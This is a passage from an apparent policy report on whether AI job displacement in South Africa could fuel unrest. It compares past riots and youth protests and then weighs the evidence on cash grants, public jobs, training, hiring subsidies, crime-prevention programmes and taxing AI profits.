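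Democracy seems to make a large difference to whether unemployment leads to uprisings. Among the countries with high unemployment and fast-growing schooling, those in the Middle East averaged 1.1 on a ten-point democracy scale, and the rest averaged about 8.3. Between 2005 and 2009, 13 of the 19 countries outside the region changed leaders, compared with two of the eight inside it. Where voters can remove a government, discontent may lead to an election defeat instead of an uprising. In 2024, South African voters ended the majority the African National Congress (ANC) had held since 1994.

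The theory still applies fairly well to the South African workers AI is likely to displace. Many have matric, which puts them in the group with secondary schooling that Campante and Chor studied. If AI made their skills less valuable to employers, they would give up less by protesting. Their age may matter too. Every Arab country with a major uprising had a growing share of people aged 25 to 39, while in Tunisia the share aged 15 to 24 had fallen. Workers who lose an established office career would mostly be in the older group.

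But Arab graduates were competing for too few jobs after a long expansion of schooling, and many had hoped for secure government posts. People who lose a job to software are in a different situation, and may blame their employer, foreign technology companies or their own lack of skills as readily as the president.

### South Africa's unrest of July 2021

South Africa's deadliest unrest since the end of apartheid began after former president Jacob Zuma was jailed for contempt of court. Over about eight days in July 2021, crowds looted shops and warehouses in KwaZulu-Natal, Zuma's home province, and in Gauteng, which includes Johannesburg. Prosecutors put the death toll at 354, according to allAfrica. SAHRC's *July unrest fuelled by politics* reports at least 3,400 arrests.

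The riot, which unemployment had helped to spread, put more people out of work. BusinessTech's *South Africa riots report raises serious red flags* puts the damage at about R50 billion, with some 40,000 businesses and 50,000 informal traders affected and 150,000 jobs at risk. SAnews' *SAHRC releases July 2021 unrest report* (2024) gives a figure of two million jobs "lost or affected", which would be more than one in eight of all jobs at the time. That figure presumably includes people who missed only a few days' work.

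Polity's *The National Hearing Report into the July 2021 Unrest* (2024) notes that when the unrest began in South Africa, the unemployment rate had risen from 29% to 34.4%, a record at the time, and the country was under pandemic restrictions.

The South African Human Rights Commission, an independent state body, held public hearings on the July 2021 unrest and published its findings in January 2024. It concluded that organisers had planned much of the destruction. They blocked the N3 highway, disconnected fire and security alarms, attacked communication facilities at Durban's port and bombed cash machines. The commission called them primary actors, and the people who then joined in the looting secondary actors. Living conditions were a "major factor" in how the unrest spread but "not the cause", according to Daily Maverick's *SA Human Rights Commission finds violent July 2021 riots stoked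 by agitators* (2024).

Who organised the unrest and why are still disputed. The commission could not identify the organisers. It found too little evidence to connect the unrest with Zuma's imprisonment and thought the aim was probably to destabilise the economy. Prosecutors say the aim was to force Zuma's release. They have charged 62 people with terrorism, sedition and related offences, and allege that three WhatsApp groups coordinated the violence. The trial was due to begin in July 2026 but stalled when defence lawyers withdrew (Patel, 2026, *Trial of 62 accused in July 2021 unrest stalls after attorneys withdraw*). Zuma's daughter, Duduzile Zuma-Sambudla, faces separate charges of inciting terrorism and public violence through social media posts (Banda, 2026, *Duduzile Zuma-Sambudla back in court over 2021 unrest posts*).

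An expert panel appointed by President Cyril Ramaphosa had earlier blamed conflict within the ruling ANC and failures by the police and intelligence services. The prosecutors' version fits the panel's account better than the commission's does. The timing and location of the unrest also strongly suggest a link to Zuma's imprisonment.

Unemployment can't explain when or where the violence happened. It had been very high for years, and the Eastern Cape, which had a higher rate than KwaZulu-Natal or Gauteng, saw little of the violence. Unemployment better explains why so many people joined in, because someone with a job has more to lose if caught looting. But hunger, the chance of free goods and the near absence of police could also have drawn people in, and the commission's findings don't show how many looters were unemployed.

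The events of 2026 also count against a simple link between unemployment and violence. In June the unemployment rate was again close to 34%, and the government feared a repeat of 2021. The police reallocated R600 million to prepare for a national day of marches against immigration. Africa Confidential's *Protests reveal a deeper crisis* (2026) reports that thousands demonstrated peacefully on 30 June, and interprets the marches as a sign that South Africans are losing trust in the ANC's ability to govern. Competition for jobs is a common complaint against immigrants, so the marches may be an example of the scapegoating that Ortiz expects from AI job losses, though here the cause would be high unemployment that was not due to AI.

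### The youth protests of 2024 and 2025

Young people led large protests in several low- and middle-income countries in 2024 and 2025. Each began with a different complaint, though journalists often grouped them as "Gen Z" protests.

| Country | Start | What set off the protests | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kenya | June 2024 | A finance bill that raised taxes | President William Ruto withdrew the bill |
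| Nepal | September 2025 | A ban on major social media sites, and anger about corruption | Prime Minister K.P. Sharma Oli resigned |
| Morocco | September 2025 | Deaths of women in a public maternity ward, and spending on football stadiums | The government promised more money for health and education |
| Madagascar | September 2025 | Power and water cuts | President Andry Rajoelina fled and the army took power |

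Unemployment was part of the background in all four countries. In Morocco, more than a third of the labour force aged 15 to 24 was unemployed, and many young Nepalis go abroad because they can't find decent work at home. Kenya and Madagascar have low official unemployment rates, but most of their workers are in informal jobs or farming. Bad jobs may therefore cause as much anger as unemployment, and a country's unemployment rate is a poor guide to its risk of protest.

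The immediate causes of the protests were taxes, corruption and failing services. These explain the timing better than joblessness does, since youth unemployment changes slowly and a tax bill or a social media ban arrives on a particular day. They also gave protesters specific demands, such as withdrawing a bill, which a government can do within a week, while creating a million jobs takes much longer.

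Joblessness may help to explain why the crowds were so large. Governments in many countries raise taxes and cut off electricity without being overthrown. Young people who expect a good career may tolerate a corrupt minister more easily than those who can't find work and see the minister's children living abroad on public money. Many of the organisers were educated, urban and skilled at using the internet, as Campante and Chor's theory would suggest. But students can have free time and political interests even when jobs are plentiful. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to compare employment among protesters with employment among similar people who stayed at home.

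Violence depended heavily on how the state responded to protests. In Kenya and Nepal, police shot protesters, and the deaths brought more people onto the streets. In Madagascar, the president lost power after an army unit sided with the crowds. A country's unemployment rate would have been of little use in predicting these events.

### Would losing middle-class jobs be different?

Many countries live with mass unemployment for decades without a revolt, which seems to count against the view that it leads to political crisis. South Africa has done so since the 1990s. Jordan has had frequent protests, but its monarchy survived the Arab uprisings. Long joblessness may even make people less political, as it seems to have done in the Austrian village of Marienthal.

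People who expect AI to cause unrest reply that losing middle-class prospects is a different kind of shock. Belling's prediction of new political urgency rests on this idea. Someone who has never had a secure job may have adapted to life without one, while a dismissed accountant has a mortgage and a professional network and knows what they have lost. This reply is plausible because Campante and Chor found that people who earned less than expected for their education were more inclined to protest.

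Spain is a useful test because many educated young people there lost their prospects quickly after 2008. The shock changed Spanish politics through elections and mostly peaceful protest. In May 2011 large crowds occupied city squares to protest against unemployment, spending cuts and corruption, and some of the movement's supporters later helped to build a new political party, Podemos. But Spain had unemployment benefits, a public health service and families with savings, and South Africans would have less of all three.

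The nearest historical case of unrest over labour-saving technology is the "Captain Swing" riots in England from 1830 to 1832, when farm labourers smashed the threshing machines that had taken over much of their winter work. Bruno Caprettini and Hans-Joachim Voth (2020), in *Rage Against the Machines*, found more riots in parishes that had adopted the machines. To test whether the machines were the cause, they compared parishes by how well their soil suited wheat, the crop the machines threshed best. Riots were less common where labourers could find other work.

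That last result is worrying for South Africa, where other work is scarce. But the threshing machine stood in a local barn, and villagers knew who owned it and whose work it had taken. An AI system that answers a British bank's customers is harder to find and impossible to smash. The people it affects can also vote, unlike most of the labourers.

Protest may also be less likely when AI reduces hiring than when it causes mass dismissals. If a bank dismisses 3,000 clerks on one day, they know each other, have a union and can march to its head office. If it stops hiring clerks instead, the young people it would have hired are spread across the country and mostly don't know they missed out. They may be just as poor and frustrated, but they have no event to organise around. A sudden closure of several large call centres in Cape Town or Durban is therefore probably more likely to cause protest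 than a hiring freeze that eliminates more jobs.

None of these studies measures AI job losses, and it isn't clear that anyone has tested whether such losses lead to unrest in South Africa or the other countries discussed here. Testing this would be hard at present because researchers first need to know where AI has displaced workers. Once payroll records can show that, researchers could compare protests in places that lost many office jobs to AI with protests in similar places that lost few. Until then, the case for expecting unrest from AI relies on evidence about farm machines, coffee prices and Arab graduates.

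## Which policies limit the harm

In South Africa, cash grants have the best evidence of any policy for people without work. They reduce hardship but do little for employment. Training usually gets only two or three more people in every hundred into work. Policies aimed at AI itself, such as taxing it or slowing its use, are almost untested.

People who expect a crisis tend to want income support, public jobs and taxes on AI profits. The World Bank's economists put more weight on faster AI adoption and new skills. Economists who blame unemployment on causes that predate AI want cheaper transport, better schools and fewer barriers to small businesses.

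### Unemployment insurance

Unemployment insurance pays people who contributed while they were working, so it excludes much of the workforce in developing countries. In many low- and middle-income countries, 60–80% of workers are outside formal social insurance, according to the World Bank. Three out of four people in low-income countries get no benefits if they lose a job.

In South Africa, employers and employees each pay 1% of wages into the Unemployment Insurance Fund. A dismissed worker can claim one day of benefit for every four days worked, up to a year of benefit. A clerk with four years' service who earned R8,000 a month would get about R3,500 a month for eight months, then R1,600 a month for the rest of the year. A call centre worker dismissed after a year would get about three months of benefit.

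Unemployment insurance is useful protection for workers who are dismissed. But school-leavers who have never been hired can't claim it because they haven't contributed to the fund, and four in five of the young jobseekers in De Lannoy's study had never had a job. If AI reduces employment mainly by reducing hiring, unemployment insurance will not cover most of the people who lose out. In Brazil, benefits seemed to cancel the rise in offending after layoffs, but people who receive no benefits would miss any such protection against crime.

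The World Bank wants workers to have individual accounts that they keep when they change jobs. Rwanda's voluntary savings scheme, EjoHeza, took five years to reach 3 million savers. Chile combines personal accounts with a shared fund. These accounts suit people who move between jobs or earn irregularly, but they do little for people who have never had earnings to save.

The Bank also suggests extra support that starts automatically, for example when unemployment claims in one occupation jump. A hiring freeze produces no claims, so this trigger would miss it. The Bank's other suggestion, tracking vacancies and administrative records, would work better.

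### The Social Relief of Distress grant

South Africa's Social Relief of Distress (SRD) grant is available to unemployed adults who have never worked. The government introduced it in 2020 as pandemic relief, and about 8 million people now receive it, according to Damons (2026), in *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant*. It pays R370 a month, and this year's budget for it is R35.6 billion. The amount did not rise in 2026, although the child support grant rose to R580 and the old-age grant to R2,400, according to SAnews (2026), in *Social grants to increase*.

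The R370 grant is less than half the 2024 food poverty line of R760 a month, the cost of a basic basket of food. In a household of four, one grant adds R92.50 per person. Even so, *Proposal for the extension, redesign, and repurposing of the SRD* (Orkin, Goldman and colleagues, 2024) estimates that it lifts at least 3.8 million people above the line, out of 15.5 million who would otherwise be below it. J-PAL's *Targeting South Africa's Social Relief of Distress Grant*, a project page from a research network that runs policy experiments, puts the number at 1.8 million. Both figures are modelled estimates, and they differ too much to rely heavily on either.

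Simple comparisons of recipients with non-recipients are even worse, because the state gives the grant to people who are already poor. Polity's *Flawed methods lead to dangerous conclusions on SRD lifeline* (2026) makes this objection to two papers by Bello and Dubihlela, one of which concluded that the grant reduces household income.

The grant also misses many people who need it. In April 2022 the government began checking applicants' bank accounts and rejecting anyone who received more than R350 in a month. The number of people approved fell from about 11 million to 4.2 million. The government later raised the ceiling to R624, but the check still doesn't distinguish wages from other money. A woman with no income would fail it if her brother lent her R800. *Systemic exclusion from a South African social assistance transfer* (Howson, Baduza and colleagues, 2026) found that wrongful exclusion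 led to severe hardship and hunger, and made it harder for people to earn a living.

### What the grant does for employment

In *The Effects of Cash Transfers on Adult Labor Market Outcomes*, Baird, McKenzie and Özler reviewed the international evidence on whether cash grants discourage work, as critics worry. They found reductions in work mainly among the elderly and some refugees.

Two South African studies used difference-in-differences to compare people who started receiving the SRD grant with similar people who did not. *The Labour Market Effects of Cash Transfers to the Unemployed* (Bhorat and Köhler, 2024) covers the grant's first year. *Cash transfers and labour supply under structural unemployment* (Köhler, Stanwix and Bhorat, 2026) covers a more normal period and includes people who lost the grant. The table shows the percentage-point change in the share of people doing each thing.

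| | Receiving the grant, 2020–21 | Receiving the grant, 2021–22 | Losing the grant, 2021–22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looking for work | +4.4 | +3.4 | −7.1 |
| Trying to start a business | +4.0 | +1.5 | – |
| Having a job | +6.0 | +2.2 | almost −3 |

The grant probably helps because it pays for taxi fares and mobile data and makes it less risky to try a small business. But in the later study, the gains in employment had faded to zero by the third quarter of receiving the grant, while the harm from losing it grew over time. Econ3x3's *Promises and limits* (2026), the researchers' summary, attributes the fading gains to the shortage of jobs. It also reports that when one person gets the grant and searches more, unemployed adults in the same household search a little less.

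Even the short-lived gains may overstate the grant's effect on total employment, because some recipients may have taken jobs that other people would otherwise have got. Bhorat and Köhler also had to infer who received the grant because their data didn't identify recipients directly.

In the earlier scenario where AI removes 4.5% of South African jobs, paying the grant to all 756,000 displaced workers would cost R3.4 billion a year, less than a tenth of what the grant costs now. The state could probably afford that. But R370 is under 5% of a clerk's R8,000 wage. It would buy some food but come nowhere near covering rent, so there is little reason to expect it to prevent much of the damage to health or the rise in crime that follows job loss.

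Expanding the grant would be expensive. In January 2025 the High Court ordered the government to raise the amount progressively and loosen the income limit. If the ruling survives an appeal, between 3 million and 13 million more people could qualify, and the Treasury thinks the annual cost could reach R74 billion, allAfrica reports. Orkin and colleagues estimate that a universal grant of R510 a month for all 34.6 million working-age adults would cost R211.7 billion a year, or R165 billion after recovering R46.7 billion from taxpayers.

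The government has extended the grant to March 2028. President Ramaphosa promised in February to make it permanent, but the Treasury insisted that the replacement policy go no further until the appeal judgment, according to Damons.

### Public jobs

South Africa's Presidential Employment Stimulus has paid for temporary jobs since 2020, most visibly for young people who assist in schools. Harambee (2025), which runs the recruitment platform, counts over 1 million such placements across 23,000 schools. In the first phase, assistants earned about R3,500 a month for roughly four months, or about R14,000 each. That amount would cover the SRD grant for three people for a year.

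It is much less clear what the jobs led to. Youth Capital, a campaign on youth unemployment, surveyed nearly 3,000 school assistants, most of them from the first phase, which employed over 320,000. It concluded that such jobs can be stepping stones if the government designs them well. But a survey of participants alone can't show whether they did better than they would have without the jobs.

The Youth Employment Service places young people with companies. Arendse's *1976–2026* (2026), a research paper for Parliament, reports over 104,000 placements, with about 42% of participants moving into employment. That figure probably overstates the scheme's effect, because companies probably chose promising applicants, many of whom would have found work anyway. In the Siyakha study of several South African youth programmes, participants were 9% more likely to find jobs, yet 54% remained unemployed,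 according to Daily Maverick's *Youth in job programmes are more likely to find work, study finds* (2019).

Better evidence comes from Côte d'Ivoire, where organisers used a lottery to choose among young urban applicants for seven months of public work at the minimum wage. Participants earned and saved more during the programme. Fifteen months after it ended, they still had more savings but were no more likely to have a job.

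A public job may still have benefits beyond its wage. *The Psychosocial Value of Employment* (Hussam et al., 2022) compared Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh who were offered paid work with others who were offered the same amount of cash without work. The work improved mental health considerably, while the cash did little. If this holds in South Africa, the benefits to people while they hold public jobs could justify the jobs, whatever happens afterwards. But refugees in a camp have almost nothing else to do, so the effect could well be smaller in Soweto.

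The job guarantee that Belling's party wants would be very expensive. At the minimum wage of R30.23 an hour, a year of full-time work costs about R62,900 in wages. Hiring all 8.6 million unemployed people would cost about R541 billion a year, nearly twice the government's entire budget for social grants, before paying for supervisors or materials. Hiring them for two days a week would cost R216 billion. The government would recover some of this through taxes and lower grant payments, but discouraged jobseekers would probably apply too, adding to the cost. A guarantee on that scale is unaffordable, though a programme for 18- to 24-year-olds who have never worked could be affordable.

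### Training and hiring subsidies

Training is the most popular response to automation, but one of the more disappointing. *How Effective Are Active Labor Market Policies in Developing Countries?* (David McKenzie, 2017) reviewed randomised trials and found that vocational training raised employment by only about two percentage points on average, at a cost of $17,000 to $60,000 for each extra person in work. McKenzie argued that the effect is small partly because people in poor cities are often better at finding the available jobs than policymakers assume.

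Early results can also overstate a programme's lasting benefits. *The long-term effect of a job training programme for youths in Peru* (2024) followed participants in an experiment for ten years. Training increased their formal employment and earnings at first, but the gains quickly disappeared.

A two-year retraining course in basic coding or bookkeeping may prepare people displaced by AI for work that AI agents can do by the time the course ends. None of the trials in McKenzie's review tested retraining for this group.

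The Philippines has had more success with subsidised jobs for poor students. 3ie, an organisation that funds evaluations of development programmes, reports that participants were 70% more likely than a comparison group to have a job when surveyed. The programme cost about $1,920 per job found, which 3ie calls high but is a small fraction of McKenzie's figures for training. It may look cheap partly because any job counted, including short-term work with local government.

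Hiring subsidies are especially relevant to AI because they make beginners cheaper to employ when firms are deciding whether to hire them. South Africa's Employment Tax Incentive gives firms up to R1,500 a month for a low-paid young worker in the first year and up to R750 in the second. Fadiran finds in *Persistence in employment of youth post-wage subsidy* that young people hired with the subsidy later had better job prospects than others, and that the advantage was larger for men than for women. But the incentive seems to have had little effect on total employment. Firms may be claiming it for people they would have hired anyway, or hiring subsidised workers in place of slightly older ones.

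In Jordan, Matthew Groh and colleagues (2016) gave vouchers to young women leaving college that covered the minimum wage for up to six months. The women's employment rose by 38 percentage points while the vouchers lasted, then fell back almost completely. Employers evidently didn't think the women were worth the full minimum wage, or had no lasting need for them. AI could make this outcome more common if it keeps getting better at junior work.

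### Help with finding a job

Some of the cheapest successful policies help employers recognise good applicants. Eliana Carranza, Robert Garlick and colleagues (2022) worked with Harambee to test the skills of nearly 7,000 young jobseekers in Johannesburg. Those who received a certificate of their results to show employers were about five percentage points more likely to be working a few months later. Stellenbosch University also describes promising trials of job-search assistance in South Africa and recommends combining such help with whatever replaces the SRD grant, though nobody has yet tested it nationally.

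A certificate helps its holder stand out, but that advantage shrinks as more applicants have one. If every applicant had one, firms might choose better, but they would not hire more people unless the better information also led them to create jobs.

Bruno Crépon, Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) tested job placement help in France by varying the share of educated young jobseekers in each area who received it. Those who got help found jobs faster, but partly at the expense of those who didn't, and this displacement was worse where jobs were scarce. South Africa has far fewer jobs per applicant than France, so a national programme there could have much weaker results than the trials suggest.

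Cheaper transport may have similar limits. Bhorat and Köhler describe an experiment by Banerjee and Sequeira in which lower search costs led people to search more for work. When they didn't find a job quickly, they went back to looking near home, where jobs were also scarce.

AI itself might give jobseekers better advice. The University of Cape Town's Development Policy Research Unit (DPRU) is preparing a trial of an AI career-guidance tool for young jobseekers. At a workshop in March, experts tried a beta version and commented on the planned trial (DPRU, 2026). The DPRU has published no results.

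Making self-employment easier might do more for total employment, because it doesn't depend on an employer having a vacancy. The SRD studies describe this as one of the most compelling priorities, given how little informal work South Africa has. New traders would still need customers, but letting more people trade legally would cost cities very little, and cities could try it in a few districts first and compare them with others.

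### Preventing crime and violence

A policy can reduce crime without creating jobs. For *Reducing Crime and Violence* (2017), Christopher Blattman, Julian Jamison and Margaret Sheridan recruited 999 young men in Monrovia, the capital of Liberia, many of whom lived by theft or drug dealing. They offered each man, at random, eight weeks of group cognitive behavioural therapy, $200 in cash, both or neither. This kind of therapy teaches people to notice and change habits of thought. Men in the therapy practised controlling their anger and planning ahead, and tried out ordinary behaviour such as visiting a bank.

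Therapy reduced crime and violence at first. After a year the effect had largely faded among men who received only therapy, but it lasted among those who also received the cash. Ten years later, crimes such as robbery were still about half as common in that group as among men who received neither. Therapy and cash together cost about $530 per man.

The cash did not work by setting the men up in lasting businesses, since their extra earnings had disappeared within a year. The researchers think it gave them time to practise a new way of life before they had to worry about money again. (In Blattman's separate experiment with Liberian ex-fighters, the expectation of future cash also did most to keep men away from recruiters.)

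*Summer Jobs Reduce Violence Among Disadvantaged Youth* (Heller, 2014) reports a trial in Chicago. The city held a lottery among 1,634 teenagers from violent neighbourhoods for places in a programme of eight weeks' part-time work at the minimum wage. Over 16 months, those who won places had 43% fewer arrests for violent crime than those who did not, or about four fewer per 100 teenagers. Most of the drop came after the jobs had ended, so the programme did more than keep them busy. Property crime did not clearly fall, although one would expect it to if the teenagers had mainly needed money.

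Chicago's jobs programme cost about $3,000 per teenager, or roughly $76,000 for each arrest it prevented. Prices in South Africa are much lower, but the jobs would still have to go to people at high risk of violence to be good value. Most displaced clerks will never commit a serious crime, so offering therapy to all of them would waste nearly all the money. A programme for young men already close to gangs on the Cape Flats would be more promising, though the Liberian results may not hold where gangs are better organised and may punish members who leave.

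The table compares the costs of the main programmes, converting rand at R18 to the dollar.

| Programme | Cost | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|
| SRD grant | $250 per person a year | 2.2 more people in work per 100, for about six months |
| School assistant job | $780 per person for four months | No reliable estimate |
| Vocational training | $17,000–60,000 per extra person in work | About 2 more people in work per 100 |
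| Student jobs, Philippines | $1,920 per job found | 70% more participants in work |
| Therapy and cash, Liberia | $530 per person | About half as much robbery ten years later |
| Summer jobs, Chicago | $3,000 per person | 4 fewer violent-crime arrests per 100 over 16 months |

### Speeding up AI or slowing it down

The case for rapid adoption is strongest in industries that sell abroad. If South African call centres avoid AI to protect jobs, a British retailer can move its contract to Manila or use its own AI system. In Harambee and Bridgespan's scenarios, outsourcing employs up to twice as many people if the country prepares well. These scenarios are an argument for adoption, but nobody has tested whether subsidising AI or AI training in these firms leads to more hiring.

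In industries that serve South Africans, the government has more control. It could require banks to keep a person available to customers who ask for one. Some foreign governments might do the same for their own customers, and a British rule of that kind would probably protect more jobs in Durban than a South African one. The South African rule would raise costs for local customers and perhaps slow growth. The state also employs many clerks, so it can keep hiring young people for its own offices and train them to work with AI.

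South Africa's Labour Relations Act already applies when an employer dismisses staff for economic, technological or structural reasons, as United Nations University's *Balancing Job Security and Collective Rights in an Increasingly Automated World* explains. Section 189 requires the employer to consult the staff or their union, consider alternatives and give severance pay. Section 189A adds steps for large dismissals at bigger firms, including a waiting period of about 60 days during which an outside facilitator can help.

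This gives workers time and a chance to bargain, but rarely much money. The legal minimum severance is one week's pay for each completed year of service. A clerk who earns R8,000 a month after ten years' service would get about R18,500, which the employer could recover in under three months of saved wages.

The law doesn't cover hiring freezes because nobody loses an existing job. If an insurer leaves a vacancy unfilled and gives the work to an AI agent, there is no one to consult or compensate. Stricter rules on dismissal could even encourage firms to shrink this way. Requiring large employers to report how many beginners they hire each year would be more realistic than forcing companies to fill every vacancy, which would be unworkable because they have many good reasons to leave posts empty. The reports would show the government where hiring subsidies or public jobs are most needed.

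### Taxing profits earned abroad

Ortiz and others want to fund these policies by taxing the profits from AI. The World Bank suggests that large firms that gain from AI could pay fees towards retraining. But much of the profit from AI belongs to companies outside the countries that lose the jobs.

In *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development*, Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz (2021) argue that if AI makes a country richer as a whole, its government can in principle tax the winners to compensate the losers, but not if the winners live abroad. AI could also reduce the world's demand for cheap labour, which is much of what poorer countries have to sell. Such a country might then become poorer overall and have no gains to redistribute.

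How much South Africa can tax depends on who adopts the AI. Suppose a Johannesburg insurer replaces 31 clerks, who cost it about R3 million a year, with an AI service costing R1 million. Its taxable profit rises by R2 million, and the 27% company tax brings in an extra R540,000, enough to replace about 18% of the clerks' lost wages. If a British bank uses the same service to replace R3 million of work in Durban, the bank and the AI company share the gain and South Africa collects almost nothing.

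South Africa charges value-added tax on digital services that consumers buy from foreign companies, but the customers pay most of it. Some countries have gone further and taxed foreign technology companies' local revenue. India did this with online advertising, then dropped the tax in 2025 during trade talks with the United States. A tax on local revenue would also not cover the British bank's purchase of AI, which takes place outside South Africa.

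Korinek and Stiglitz therefore call for international cooperation, so that countries where companies have customers or workers can claim a share of the tax. Governments have negotiated over taxing large multinationals for more than a decade without bringing such a system fully into force. Even the main proposal would divide profits according to where customers are, which would give little to a country that has lost call-centre jobs but buys few AI services. For the next few years, South Africa will probably have to fund any help for displaced workers from taxes it already collects.
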